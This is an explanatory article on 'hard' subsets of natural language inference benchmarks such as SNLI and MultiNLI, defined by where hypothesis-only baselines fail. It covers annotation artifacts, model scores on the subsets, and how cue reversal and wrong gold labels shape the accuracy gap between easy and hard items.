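# Hard evaluation subsets defined by the failures of partial-input baselines

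## What is a hard subset?

A hard subset is the part of a benchmark's test set that a partial-input baseline gets wrong. Many benchmarks consist of items with two or more parts, such as a passage and a question or a photograph and a question, and the correct answer should depend on all the parts together. A partial-input baseline is a model trained on just one of those parts. When it answers an item correctly, the item may contain a giveaway, and a correct answer from a full-input model, which receives the whole item, is then weak evidence that the model has the ability being tested. Researchers therefore set those items aside and score full-input models on the rest.

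The practice took shape in 2018 in work on natural language inference, and that task still gives the simplest examples.

### Natural language inference and its two big datasets

Natural language inference is the task of labeling how two sentences are related. The premise describes a situation, and the hypothesis makes a claim about it. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, *contradiction* if it is definitely false, and *neutral* if it might be true.

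Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give the example premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" follows from it, since one woman and two men make three. The hypothesis "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" is neutral, because the premise doesn't give her reasons. The hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" is a contradiction.

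In principle, nobody should be able to determine the label without the premise. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) illustrates this with the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool." The label is entailment if the premise is about two boys swimming in the pool, neutral if it is about two girls playing basketball, and contradiction if the swimmers are two women. A reader who saw only the hypothesis could only guess, and would be right about a third of the time if the three labels were equally common.

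*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the dataset that made the task popular, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs. Nearly all the premises are captions of photographs from Flickr. About 2,500 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. A worker saw a caption without its photograph and, for each of three given labels, wrote a new caption to fit it: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The instructions gave the example of a caption about two dogs running through a field, with the model answers "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

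Four more workers labeled each test pair. The gold label, which the dataset counts as correct, is the label that at least three of the five people chose, counting the original writer.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, a dataset of 433,000 pairs built in much the same way. Its premises come from ten genres of American English, including fiction, telephone conversations, government documents and travel guides. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so MultiNLI has two test sets, a "matched" one from those five genres and a "mismatched" one from the other five.

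### What writing to order leaves behind

A worker who has to write a definitely false caption for one photograph after another will probably settle on a method. Gururangan and colleagues infer several methods from the finished sentences. A quick way to write a true caption is to make the premise vaguer, for example by changing a dog to an animal or a beach to "outdoors". For a neutral caption, the worker can add a purpose, as in the caption about the bamboo seller's family. For a false one, the worker can add a negation or say that the people are sleeping, since sleeping rules out almost anything else that people do in photographs.

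The result is an annotation artifact, a pattern that predicts the gold label because of how the data were written or collected. A feature such as the word "not" is a cue, and a model that predicts the label from the cue without comparing the two sentences is taking a shortcut. The problem is in the sample as a whole, where "not" appears too often under one label. Each item can still be labeled correctly, and the sentence about the bamboo seller who takes no money does contradict its premise.

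To find such words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word *w* and each label *c* in the training set:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The fraction divides how often the word and the label occur together by how often they would if they were independent. The PMI is zero for an uninformative word and positive for one that favors the label. The fraction also equals p(c|w)/p(c), the label's share among sentences with the word divided by its share overall. With three equally common labels, the fraction therefore cannot exceed 3, and the PMI cannot exceed log 3, or about 1.10 in natural logarithms.

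In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) counted 1,784 SNLI training hypotheses containing "nobody is". All of them are contradictions, so the phrase has the highest possible pointwise mutual information (PMI) with that label. SNLI hypotheses containing "is sleeping" are contradictions 86% of the time, which gives a PMI of about 0.95.

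The raw formula also gives the maximum score to a word that occurs only twice, both times in contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the raw count under each label before computing the scores. This lowers the score of the word with two occurrences to about 0.01, but that of "nobody is" only to about 1.00.

The words most strongly associated with each label in SNLI seem to reflect the methods workers presumably used. "Outdoors", "instrument" and "animal" go with entailment, "tall", "sad" and "favorite" with neutral, and "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" with contradiction ("cat" probably because many of the captions feature dogs). Length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (roughly words), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. But no single cue word appears in a large share of the examples. None of the five strongest contradiction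 words appears in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions.

The instructions may have caused some of these cues. The example answers about the two dogs contain "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, and Gururangan and colleagues think that they primed the workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave almost the same instructions to three language models, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and trained classifiers on the resulting hypotheses alone. These classifiers reached 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% for one trained and tested on the human-written hypotheses. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. The models had possibly seen SNLI during training, although their sentences shared few words with the human ones. Still, it looks as if asking for a sentence to fit a given label is enough to produce cues, whether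 a person or a language model writes it.

Bias can also come from sources other than writing to order. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested ten datasets and found the largest relative gains over always giving the most common label on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two in which people had written hypotheses to order. But a model that saw only hypotheses also got 86.6% on a dataset that researchers had generated from templates, where always giving the most common label gets 65.4%. Some of those hypotheses claim, for example, that experts were sentient during some event. Anyone who knows what an expert is can get that right without a premise, and it seems harsh to call this cheating. Poliak and colleagues treat it as a different kind of bias that comes from regularities in the world.

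### Partial-input baselines

A list of suspicious words does not show how much of a dataset is open to guessing, because a classifier can add up many weak cues in one sentence. A partial-input baseline measures the total. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, break the procedure into four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep. For natural language inference this is usually the hypothesis.
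2. Cut every item in the training set and the test set down to that part, leaving the gold labels as they are.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.

For natural language inference, these steps produce a hypothesis-only classifier. The same steps work with the question alone for benchmarks with questions about images, or with the answer options alone for multiple-choice benchmarks. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) groups all of these as partial-input models.

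The third step is easy to skip, but it matters because a model's training data may include only whole items. If that model fails on an item with a part missing, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than a lack of cues. For example, Tsuchiya trained two neural networks on full SNLI pairs, then replaced every word of the test premises with a symbol for "unknown word". The networks scored 54.1% and 48.6%, while Naive Bayes, a much simpler method that only multiplies word probabilities, scored 63.3% after training on hypotheses alone.

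If a partial-input baseline scores well above guessing, the visible part of the input contains usable cues. The score does not identify those cues, as Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) point out in *Beyond Leaderboards*, and *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) adds that it does not prove that a full-input model relies on them. A low score is even weaker evidence. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing, and concludes that the data are robust against simple artifacts. The result shows only that the models tested could not use the hypotheses alone to predict the labels.

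Three groups developed hypothesis-only classifiers at about the same time. On SNLI, Tsuchiya's classifier scored 63.3%, Gururangan et al.'s 67.0% and Poliak et al.'s 69.0%. Tsuchiya and Gururangan et al. also split the test set in two according to which examples their classifiers got wrong.

### The split

Let each test item *i* have a gold label *yᵢ*, and let *bᵢ* be the label that the partial-input baseline *b* predicts after seeing only its part of the item. Then

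$$\text{Hard}_b = \{\, i : b_i \neq y_i \,\}, \qquad \text{Easy}_b = \{\, i : b_i = y_i \,\}$$

Every item falls into exactly one of the two sets. The easy subset's share of the test set equals the baseline's accuracy, and by construction the baseline scores 100% on the easy subset and zero on the hard one. In Tsuchiya's version, 6,219 of SNLI's 9,824 test items are easy and 3,605 are hard. Entailments make up 36.6% of his easy items but 30.3% of his hard ones, because his classifier was better at classifying them.

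The subscript *b* is needed because different baselines leave different hard subsets. Tsuchiya's classifier leaves 37% of the SNLI test set in the hard subset, and the classifier of Gururangan and colleagues leaves 33%. Feng and colleagues used BERT, a stronger pretrained language model, which reached 70.1% on hypotheses alone and so left 30%. An item can belong to one of these subsets and not to another. Each split follows a classifier's errors rather than a named attribute. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022), by contrast, divides MultiNLI into six groups by label and by the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never".

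The word "hard" is also slightly misleading, since it suggests items that are difficult to solve. Feng and colleagues give an example from SNLI that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The premise describes a young boy smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." Any reader can see the contradiction, but the classifier, given only the hypothesis, predicted entailment. That error puts the item in the hard subset, even though it is about as easy as the task gets when the premise is included.

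Collecting the failures of a full-input model would give a very different set. A model that sees both sentences can fail because the vocabulary is rare, because the inference takes several steps, or because the gold label is doubtful. Doubtful labels are not a negligible matter in SNLI. Bowman and colleagues report that all five people agreed on only 58.3% of the pairs they checked, and that for 6.8% the majority overruled the person who had written the sentence. A test made of full-input failures selects for difficulty of any kind, including bad labels. A hard subset in the sense used here has a narrower aim, which is to remove the items that a model could have got right without reading the premise. (It does not keep bad labels out. A hypothesis-only classifier will often miss those too.)

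Researchers still use the SNLI hard subset, and some treat it as clean. *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the part of the data where surface heuristics such as negation in the hypothesis are absent, and uses a sample from it to test whether the paper's own method resists bias. In the same paper, a crude baseline that uses only the word overlap between the premise and hypothesis did better on the hard items than on the easy ones. A hypothesis-only classifier could not detect this cue because measuring overlap requires both sentences.

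A full-input model that does well on a hard subset may resist shortcuts in general, or it may only be able to do without the particular cues learned by the baseline that defined the subset. The value of hard subsets depends on which is true.

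## How were the SNLI and MultiNLI hard subsets built, and how do models score on them?

Most papers that report a score on "SNLI-hard" or "MNLI-hard" use the subsets that Gururangan and colleagues released in 2018, or versions built with the same method.

### The fastText split

The baseline behind these subsets is fastText, a text classifier that was simple even by 2018 standards. It learns a vector for each word and each bigram (pair of neighboring words), averages a sentence's vectors and passes the average to a linear classifier. Bigrams are its only information about word order. "The dog chases the man" and "the man chases the dog" contain the same words, so fastText can distinguish them only because the first contains the bigram "dog chases" and the second contains "man chases".

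Gururangan and colleagues trained one classifier on SNLI's hypotheses and another on MultiNLI's. Unlike the SNLI classifier, the MultiNLI classifier also used strings of four characters and ignored words that appeared fewer than 10 times in the training data. The last column below is 100% minus the classifier's accuracy.

| Test set | Always giving the most common label | fastText on hypotheses | Share left in the hard subset |
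| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 33.0% |
| MultiNLI matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 47.7% |

For SNLI, 33.0% of the 9,824 test items is about 3,240, which is consistent with the hard subset size of 3,200 given in Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*.

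Gururangan and colleagues also tried logistic regression on words and character strings, and a neural network with the premise removed, and got results similar to fastText's.

They then retrained three of the best full-input models of the time on the ordinary training sets. The Decomposable Attention Model (DAM) matches words in the hypothesis to words in the premise and compares the matched pairs, mostly ignoring word order. The Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) first runs each sentence through a recurrent network, so that the vector for a word depends on its neighbors. The Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN) compares every word of one sentence with every word of the other and processes the resulting grid much like an image. Their accuracies, in percent, were:

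| Test items | DAM | ESIM | DIIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI, easy | 92.4 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| SNLI, hard | 69.4 | 71.3 | 72.7 |
| SNLI, all | 84.7 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| MultiNLI matched, easy | 85.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| MultiNLI matched, hard | 55.8 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| MultiNLI matched, all | 72.0 | 74.1 | 77.0 |
| MultiNLI mismatched, easy | 85.7 | 85.2 | 86.8 |
| MultiNLI mismatched, hard | 56.2 | 58.9 | 64.4 |
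| MultiNLI mismatched, all | 72.1 | 73.1 | 76.5 |

All three models score lower on the hard items, by 21 to 23 points on SNLI and 22 to 30 on MultiNLI. Only a third of SNLI's items are hard, but they account for about two thirds of DAM's errors. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts in the hypothesis, though a gap like this can have other causes.

The full score should be the average of the other two, weighted by the size of each subset. For DAM on SNLI,

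$$0.670 \times 92.4 + 0.330 \times 69.4 = 84.8,$$

which is close enough to the reported 84.7. The MultiNLI rows don't work out quite so well. Working backwards from the matched scores, all three models imply that about 55% of the items are easy, but fastText's accuracy was 53.9%. On the mismatched set they imply 54%, compared with 52.3%. That is more than rounding can explain. Perhaps the run of fastText that split the test sets was not the run whose accuracy went into the paper. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusions, but it suggests that the true hard shares for MultiNLI are closer to 45% and 46% than to the figures in the first table.

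### More than one "MNLI-hard"

Gururangan and colleagues released the hard subsets through the SNLI website and Kaggle, a machine learning competition site. The MultiNLI test labels are not public, so researchers must submit predictions to an online system, which limits the number of attempts, to get a score on the MultiNLI hard subsets.

To get around this, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained a new hypothesis-only fastText classifier and collected the examples it misclassified in MultiNLI's two development sets, whose labels are public. "MNLI-hard" can therefore mean any of four subsets, drawn from the matched or mismatched portion of either the test or the development data.

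Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, ran BERT on all four. On the mismatched hard items, it scored 77.8% in the development version and 75.8% in the test version. Its scores on the full mismatched sets were much closer together, at 84.2% and 83.5%. The two-point gap on the hard items is larger than the gain that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got from either of their debiasing methods when they trained BERT on MultiNLI, so it is risky to compare a development score in one paper with a test score in another.

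### Scores of later models

The most useful later scores on the SNLI hard subset come from two papers by the same group. In the earlier one, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), *HypoNLI*, the researchers trained six models on SNLI and tested them on the original hard subset and on a new hard set of their own, described below. In the later paper, Liu and colleagues trained the same six architectures on MultiNLI and tested them on the SNLI hard subset. Here are both sets of results, in percent:

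| Model | Trained on SNLI: full test set | Trained on SNLI: original hard subset | Trained on SNLI: HypoNLI hard set | Trained on MultiNLI: original SNLI hard subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InferSent | 84.5 | 69.3 | 58.9 | 52.1 |
| DAM | 85.8 | 72.0 | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| ESIM | 87.6 | 75.2 | 68.2 | 55.1 |
| BERT (base) | 90.5 | 80.3 | 71.2 | 72.2 |
| XLNet (base) | 90.9 | 80.7 | 73.6 | 73.1 |
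| RoBERTa (base) | 91.7 | 82.7 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

InferSent, which turns each sentence into a single vector before comparing them, is from the same period as DAM and ESIM. The bottom three models learn from large amounts of ordinary text before they learn from inference data, which clearly improved scores on the hard subset. BERT's score is reproducible, since Wu and colleagues got 80.3% and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got 80.5%. The older models' scores vary more. DAM scores 2.6 points higher here than in 2018 and ESIM 3.9 points higher, presumably because of differences in code and settings.

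The accuracy gap between easy and hard items has narrowed but not closed. BERT's full and hard scores imply an accuracy of about 95.5% on the easy items, 15 points higher than on the hard ones. The gap is 21 points for DIIN and about 13 for RoBERTa.

Larger models have added little on SNLI. Wu and colleagues report 83.6% on the hard subset for both RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-xxlarge. Scores on MultiNLI kept rising, with matched hard scores of 64.1% for DIIN, 76.4% for BERT, 81.7% for RoBERTa-base, 85.4% for RoBERTa-large and 86.4% for ALBERT. The last four are apparently development-set scores, so they are not strictly comparable with DIIN's. Earlier models scored much lower on MultiNLI's hard items than on SNLI's, but the best of these models score slightly higher on MultiNLI's. SNLI's doubtful labels may limit scores on its hard subset, but none of these papers tested that.

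The last column of the table shows a transfer setting, in which the models had never trained on SNLI. All six models do worse in this setting, the three older ones by 17 to 20 points and the three pretrained ones by 6 to 8. Although a model that has not trained on SNLI has had less chance to pick up its particular cues, it has also missed things that help on the hard items, probably including the style of photo captions and where SNLI's annotators drew the line between neutral and contradiction. A transfer score therefore reflects both the difficulty of the hard items and the difficulty of unfamiliar data. The best model in this setting, RoBERTa-large, scored 80.0%, about what the much smaller BERT-base scores after training on SNLI.

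### Large language models

The only published score for a large language model on either dataset's hard subset appears to be for GPT-4o (May 2024 version). Ignatev and colleagues compared it with a fine-tuned RoBERTa on samples of 276 easy and 285 hard SNLI items. GPT-4o classified 96.3% of the easy items and 85.6% of the hard ones correctly, while RoBERTa scored 98.9% and 83.1%.

GPT-4o has a smaller gap than RoBERTa, 10.7 points against 15.8. But it leads RoBERTa by only 2.5 points on the hard items, and with 285 items the margin of error on a hard score is about plus or minus four points. The samples are also not random, because every premise in them comes with exactly three hypotheses from the same subset. The hard sample therefore includes only premises for which fastText failed at least three times. Most of GPT-4o's drop came from neutral items, where its score fell from 94.3% to 74.3%,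 compared with a fall from 98.9% to 92.1% on contradictions.

GPT-4o may also have been trained on the test items, which have been public since 2015. Ignatev and colleagues chose RoBERTa as their main text-only comparison partly because they could be sure it had not been trained on them.

Other recent work on language models and inference uses the full test sets. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini scored 85.0% on SNLI when prompted and 92.5% after fine-tuning on 10,000 SNLI examples. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82.4% and 92.6%. Both prompted models did worse than BERT, which got about 90.5% after training on all of SNLI. Some of the gain from fine-tuning seems to be specific to SNLI, since fine-tuning also lowered GPT-4o-mini's average on six harder inference test sets from 64.8% to 59.6%. Stacey and colleagues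 did not use the hard subsets, so their results don't show whether the SNLI gain came mostly from the easy items.

No language model seems to have a published score on the MultiNLI hard subsets, and no model released in 2025 or 2026 seems to have one on the SNLI hard subset. The newest models with published scores seem to be several generations old.

### A stronger baseline leaves a different subset

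Gururangan and colleagues could have used a better classifier. Several groups have since trained much larger models on hypotheses alone, usually to check a new dataset rather than to split an old one. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) used RoBERTa, trained on the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI together. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) used T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base for their debiasing experiments. If each of these classifiers had drawn the split, the hard subsets would have had the following sizes:

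| Hypothesis-only classifier | SNLI accuracy | SNLI hard share | MultiNLI accuracy | MultiNLI hard share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0% | 33.0% | 52.3% (mismatched) | 47.7% |
| BERT (Feng and colleagues) | 70.1% | 29.9% | not reported | not reported |
| RoBERTa-base (Liu and colleagues) | not reported | not reported | 60.4% (mismatched) | 39.6% |
| RoBERTa (*Adversarial NLI*) | 71.8% | 28.2% | 62.0% (both sets) | 38.0% |
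| T5-XXL (*Entailed Between the Lines*) | 70.9% | 29.1% | 64.2% | 35.8% |

On SNLI, a great deal of extra computing power buys only a few points. Averaging word vectors already finds most of what any of these models can get from the hypotheses. On MultiNLI there was more left to find, and the hard subset would shrink by about a quarter. (Some of the MultiNLI figures are for development data, so the comparison is rough.)

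Filtering also changes the mix of labels. T5-XXL correctly labels 70% of MultiNLI's contradictions from the hypothesis alone but only 57% of its entailments. If the three labels are about equally common in MultiNLI, the resulting hard subset would be about 40% entailments and 28% contradictions, which would favor a model that tends to answer "entailment".

The sizes of two such subsets don't determine how many items they share. Going by size alone, RoBERTa's hard SNLI items could all be among fastText's, or none of them could. The true overlap must be somewhere in between, but nobody seems to have published a count. In the closest analysis, Liu and colleagues ran ten models three times each and correlated their scores across several hard and adversarial test sets. The correlations show whether models that do well on one set also do well on another, but not whether the sets contain the same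 items, and better models tend to do better on most tests anyway.

Without seeing the premises, RoBERTa scores 71.8% on SNLI, 4.8 points more than fastText's 67.0%. Even if RoBERTa got all of fastText's easy items right, it would still have to get about 15% of fastText's hard items right to reach that score. It surely misses some of the easy items, so the real share must be higher. Some of those correct answers will be luck, but guessing alone would not beat fastText overall. RoBERTa is using information in the hypotheses that fastText missed, and a full-input model could use it too.

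### HypoNLI, a split by listed patterns

In *HypoNLI*, Liu and colleagues used an explicit list of patterns instead of the classifier's overall prediction. They searched the training hypotheses for patterns of up to three words or punctuation marks, allowing small gaps, that occur at least 50 times and appear with one particular label in more than 80% of cases for SNLI or more than 70% for MultiNLI. For example, the pattern "tall human" appears with the neutral label in 99.7% of cases.

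A test item is hard if it contains at least one of these patterns and every pattern in it points to a wrong label. It is easy if they all point to the gold label. Items with conflicting patterns, or with none, belong to neither set.

In the easy example, the premise describes two cats playing on a bed, and the hypothesis is "The dogs are playing on the bed." Hypotheses ending in "bed" are contradictions 83.2% of the time, and the gold label here is also contradiction. In the hard example, the premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat, and the hypothesis is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat." The word "no" suggests contradiction and "his way" suggests neutral, but the gold label is entailment.

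That label looks wrong, because "bare-chested" means the man has no shirt on, and he may still have chest hair. One example proves little, but it illustrates a weakness of the method. If a pattern predicts the label correctly nearly all the time, the exceptions are a natural place to find labeling mistakes.

On SNLI, the rule produces 327 hard items and 1,760 easy ones, and leaves out almost four-fifths of the test set. The paper labels the larger set hard and the smaller one easy when it gives their sizes, apparently by mistake. In the October paper, the hard set from MultiNLI's mismatched data has about 370 items, which matches the smaller of the two numbers given for that data. It also makes sense that 84% of the items in the two SNLI sets are easy, because the patterns had to be right more than 80% of the time to be listed.

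All six models score 7 to 10 points lower on the HypoNLI hard set than on the original hard subset, probably because every item in the HypoNLI set has a strong cue that points to the wrong label. The original subset contains such items too, but it also contains items with no cue to mislead a full-input model, because fastText has to guess a label even when the hypothesis has no useful cues, and the items it guesses wrong go into the hard subset.

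The six models rank in the same order on both sets. With only 327 items, though, the 2.2-point gap between XLNet and RoBERTa could easily be due to chance.

### Hard splits of other inference datasets

Researchers could make the same kind of split for many other datasets. Poliak and colleagues found that a hypothesis-only model did significantly better than always giving the most common label on six of the ten datasets they tested. But few of those datasets have an established hard subset, and the "hard" part of a newer dataset may be defined differently.

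In *OCNLI* (2020), a Chinese inference dataset, annotators wrote up to three hypotheses for the same premise and label. *OCNLI* rates the first easy, the second medium and the third hard without using a baseline, on the assumption that people start with the most obvious inference. *SEA-NLI* has a normal set and a hard set. On the Southeast Asian-language version, Gemma-3-27B had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 87.2 on the normal set and 76.9 on the hard set when given both sentences. Given only the hypotheses, it scored slightly higher on the hard set (27.9) than on the normal set (23.6), whereas it would have scored zero on a set made up of examples it got wrong from the hypothesis alone.

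The split most similar to the original subsets is from MedNLI, the dataset introduced in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018). Its premises come from the medical histories of hospital patients, and physicians wrote the hypotheses. Despite the physicians' expertise, the hypotheses still contained cues to the label. The hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues scored 61.9 on MedNLI, between its results for SNLI and MultiNLI. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) found that the physicians often contradicted a premise by saying that the patient was fine, for example with a normal heart rhythm. Most of the patients were in intensive care, so a hypothesis that describes a healthy patient is a good clue that the label is contradiction.

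Herlihy and Rudinger used a filtering algorithm, AFLite, instead of simply collecting one classifier's errors. AFLite trains 64 small classifiers on random parts of the data, removes up to 500 of the items they most reliably get right, and repeats this on the rest. The items that remain at the end are the "difficult" ones.

They then tested an ordinary fastText classifier on the result. Using only hypotheses, it scored 63% on the full test set, 65% on the easy part and 40% on the difficult part, where always choosing the most common label scores 37%. Its score on the difficult part is above zero because other classifiers did the filtering.

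It is unclear how well a good full-input model would do on the difficult items. Herlihy and Rudinger ran the filter a second time with the premises included, but they again tested the result with fastText, which can't compare two sentences. Adding the premise lowered fastText's score on the full test set from 63% to 51%.

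## Why do models score lower on a hard subset?

Gururangan and colleagues attribute DAM's 23-point gap between easy and hard SNLI items to cues in the hypothesis, and they are probably right. But the items a classifier gets wrong also differ from the rest in other ways, some of which would lower the score of a model that never used a cue.

### The cues point the wrong way

Selecting the test items that a partial-input baseline gets wrong can reverse a cue instead of removing it. For example, 86% of the SNLI hypotheses that contain "is sleeping" are contradictions. Suppose a hypothesis-only classifier answers "contradiction" every time the phrase appears. Out of 100 test items with the phrase, 86 would go into the easy subset and 14 into the hard one, and none of those 14 would be a contradiction. Within the hard subset, the phrase would then be a perfect sign that the label is something else.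 Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that removing the contradictions that contain "no" would likewise create a new artifact, because the word would be left mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses.

The same goes for the classifier's answer as a whole. On every hard item that answer is wrong, so it rules out one label. With *K* labels, a model that avoids the classifier's answer and picks at random among the others has an accuracy of

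$$\frac{1}{K-1}$$

which is 50% for three labels, compared with 33.3% for blind guessing. It needs no premise to do this. On a task with only two labels it would score 100%. A training method that pushes a model away from a hypothesis-only classifier's answers could therefore raise the hard score without making the model any better at inference.

Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018), in *Grounded Textual Entailment*, tested a different hypothesis-only classifier on the hard subset that Gururangan and colleagues had released. Their classifier, a recurrent network (LSTM), scored 68.5% on the full SNLI test set but only 25.6% on the subset's 3,261 items, well below the roughly 33% expected from guessing. Label imbalance can't explain the low score, because the subset has 1,058 entailments, 1,135 contradictions and 1,068 neutral items. The two scores imply that the LSTM got about 90% of the easy items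 right. It works quite differently from fastText, the classifier used to create the split, but it must have picked up many of the same cues.

Negation is one cue that remains in the hard subset, although Ignatev and colleagues took it to be absent. Using a keyword search, Vu and colleagues found negation in 185 of the 9,824 test items (1.9%) and in 55 of the 3,261 hard ones (1.7%). They also ran BiMPM, a full-input model that matches each word of one sentence against the other sentence. It got 73% of all the hard items right but only 51% of those with negation. This gap would be expected if BiMPM had learned to associate negation with contradiction, but 55 items is a small sample, and negation may just be difficult.

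If easy and hard items differed only in which answer their cues pointed to, a model that made no use of cues would score the same on both. This is the best argument for treating the gap in scores as a measure of cue use, but it holds only if the items don't differ in other ways.

### If the whole gap is copying

Suppose first that the items are alike. Let a full-input model give the same answer as the baseline with probability *c*, whatever the premise says, and let it be right with probability *a* the rest of the time. On easy items, copying always gives the right answer, and on hard items it never does:

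$$\text{easy} = c + (1-c)\,a, \qquad \text{hard} = (1-c)\,a$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves *c*, so under these assumptions the gap equals the rate of copying. For DAM on SNLI, *c* is 0.924 − 0.694 = 0.23, and *a* is 0.694 / 0.77, or about 0.90. The values are similar for the other two models from 2018, ESIM and DIIN, with a *c* of 0.21 for both and an *a* of 0.91 for ESIM and 0.92 for DIIN.

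DAM scores 84.7% on the full test set, but under the model above, it would score 90% if it stopped copying. Training rewards accuracy, so why would DAM learn to copy a classifier that is right 67% of the time on items DAM could get right 90% of the time by itself?

A more natural explanation is that DAM falls back on the cues when it can't work out the answer. If it works out the answer for 65.6% of items, follows the cue for 23.0%, and guesses at random for the remaining 11.4%, it scores 65.6 + 23.0 + 3.8 = 92.4 on the easy items and 65.6 + 3.8 = 69.4 on the hard ones, which fits the data just as well. In this case, though, the cues help DAM, because without them it would have to guess on 34.4% of items and would score about 77%.

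So two different models of DAM produce the same easy and hard scores. In both, DAM follows the cues on 23% of items. The models differ in how well DAM would do without cues, and these two scores aren't enough to determine which model is right.

### Wrong labels can produce the same kind of gap

A model that always gives the true answer will still lose points wherever the gold label is wrong, and wrong gold labels are concentrated in the hard subset.

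Here is an illustration with assumed numbers. Let 5% of the gold labels be wrong, and let the baseline agree with a fifth of those. (A fifth is about right for fastText. It gives the true label roughly two thirds of the time, and then it can't match a wrong one. If it splits its other answers evenly between the two remaining labels, it matches the wrong gold label about a sixth of the time.) The other four fifths count as errors of the baseline, so they go into the hard subset, which is 33% of the test set. The shares of wrong labels in the hard and easy subsets are then

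$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.33} \approx 12.1\%, \qquad \frac{0.05 \times 0.2}{0.67} \approx 1.5\%$$

Even a perfect model that uses no shortcut would score 87.9% on the hard items and 98.5% on the easy ones, a gap of almost 11 points. Each percentage point of wrong labels adds about two points to the gap.

With labeling errors at this rate, a perfect model would show a gap close to the 10.7 points that Ignatev and colleagues found for GPT-4o. The errors would also lower the copying estimates, and they could explain a larger share of the gap for better models. If a model's own mistakes fall evenly on the two incorrect labels, *c* drops from 0.23 to about 0.15 for DAM, and from 0.13 to about 0.04 for RoBERTa-base, which scores 82.7% on the hard items and about 96% on the easy ones.

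Nobody knows whether 5% is the right error rate for SNLI's gold labels. Bowman and colleagues found that the majority overruled the writer on 6.8% of pairs, but this doesn't measure errors in the gold labels, because the majority label became the gold label and is presumably the better one. In the same validation, individual annotators' labels matched the gold label 89.0% of the time. The remaining 11% includes slips by the annotator, mistakes in the gold label, and items with no single right answer.

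### What is known about the hard items themselves

Vu and colleagues give an example of a bad label from the SNLI test set. The premise is about a greyhound in a muzzle running around a track, and the hypothesis is "The dog is racing other dogs". The gold label is entailment, even though the dog could be alone on the track.

To study whether the photographs behind the captions help with inference, they examined 207 hard items that BiMPM got right without the photograph and wrong with it. Two of them checked the labels by hand and judged 12.6% to be wrong. The rate was 22.8% for contradictions, 15.9% for entailments and only 1.2% for neutral items. The overall rate isn't an estimate for the whole subset, because these were all items on which two versions of a model disagreed, and it is close to the 12.1% in the illustration only by coincidence.

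The same group also checked a random sample of 527 test items, of which 176 were hard. The table of wrong labels doesn't make clear which total its percentages are based on, so the hard items could have either fewer or more wrong labels than the sample as a whole.

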